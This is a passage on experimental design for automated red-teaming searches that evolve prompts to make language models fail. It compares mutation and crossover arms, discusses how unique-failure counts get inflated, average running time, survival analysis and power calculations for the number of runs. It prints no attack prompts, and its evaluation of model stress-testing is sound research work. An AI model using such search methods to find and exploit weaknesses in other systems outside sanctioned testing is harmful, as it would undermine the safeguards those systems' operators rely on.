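The number of distinct failures is a useful second outcome, but it is easy to inflate. Klees and colleagues collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL had classed as unique, and found that nine fixes to the program dealt with all of them. Crossover may be especially prone to inflating the count, because it can combine two prompts that already work into a third that exploits the same weaknesses. Language models can't be fixed as precisely as software can be patched, but a tester could ask people to group the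 failures without knowing which arm of the experiment found them, or train the model against one failure and see which others disappear.

Some runs will end without finding a failure, and leaving them out makes a search look faster than it is. Suppose two arms have 20 runs each, with a limit of 2,000 evaluations per run.

| | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that find a failure | 4 | 10 |
| Average evaluations in those runs | 1,000 | 1,500 |
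| Evaluations in all 20 runs | 36,000 | 35,000 |
| All evaluations ÷ successful runs | 9,000 | 3,500 |

A tester who restarted the search after every unsuccessful run would need about 9,000 evaluations per failure found with arm A and 3,500 with arm B, even though A looks faster if we count only the successful runs. Hansen and colleagues call this measure the average running time. It is undefined if no run finds a failure, and it depends on when the tester stops the unsuccessful runs. If most runs are unsuccessful because the limit is too low, the measure can make a search look slower than it would be with a sensible limit.

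Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare how long patients live, can also include these runs. *Magma* (2020), a collection of programs with known bugs, uses it to estimate the probability that a bug is still undiscovered after a given time. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) also reports the average time a bug survives within the limit, and uses a log-rank test to compare the survival times of two fuzzers. In the example, the average survival would be nearly the same, 1,800 evaluations for A and 1,750 for B, because B's successes came late, so it is safer to also report the share of successful runs.

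### How many runs are enough

*SoK* (2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, found that researchers interpret "a sufficient number of trials" as anything from three to 20. So few trials are enough to detect only very large differences. Hansen and colleagues point out that four successes in 15 runs are not significantly better than none in 15.

The number of runs depends on the difference the tester wants to detect. By the usual standard, an experiment should have only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The second figure is the experiment's power. If the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each arm is roughly

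7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from (1.96 + 0.84)². An observed difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold.

Suppose mutation alone finds a failure in 10% of runs and crossover doubles this to 20%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 runs per arm. With 20 runs per arm, the expected result would be two successes with mutation alone and four with crossover, a difference that could easily be chance. Detecting an increase from 10% to 50% takes about 20 runs per arm, but an increase from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300.

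If the tester compares crossover with each of the other three arms and tightens the significance threshold to allow for three tests, the tester needs about 260 runs instead of 200. The tester could instead choose one main comparison in advance. Adding runs until the difference becomes significant increases the chance of a false positive unless the test allows for it.

Four arms of 200 runs, with 2,000 evaluations per run, take 1.6 million evaluations. At 13.5 seconds per driving simulation, that is 250 days on one machine. Longer runs don't reduce the total by much. If doubling the evaluation limit raised the success rates from 10% and 20% to 19% and 36%, the experiment would need about half as many runs, each twice as long. A tester can save more time by leaving out random sampling when the failure rate it would measure is already known, or by starting with failures that are easier to find.

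Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, recommend deciding beforehand on the smallest difference worth detecting, because a very large experiment can find statistically significant differences that don't matter in practice. They also distinguish the number of runs on each problem from the number of problems. Two hundred runs per arm on one failure can show that crossover helps find that failure, but not that it helps find others.

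Campelo and Takahashi cite a result that the best way to estimate average performance over a class of problems is to use as many problems as possible, even with only one run of each algorithm on each. A tester with 200 known failures could therefore run each version of the search once per failure. This would estimate the average benefit of crossover much better than 200 runs on one failure, but would show very little about which failures crossover helps to find.
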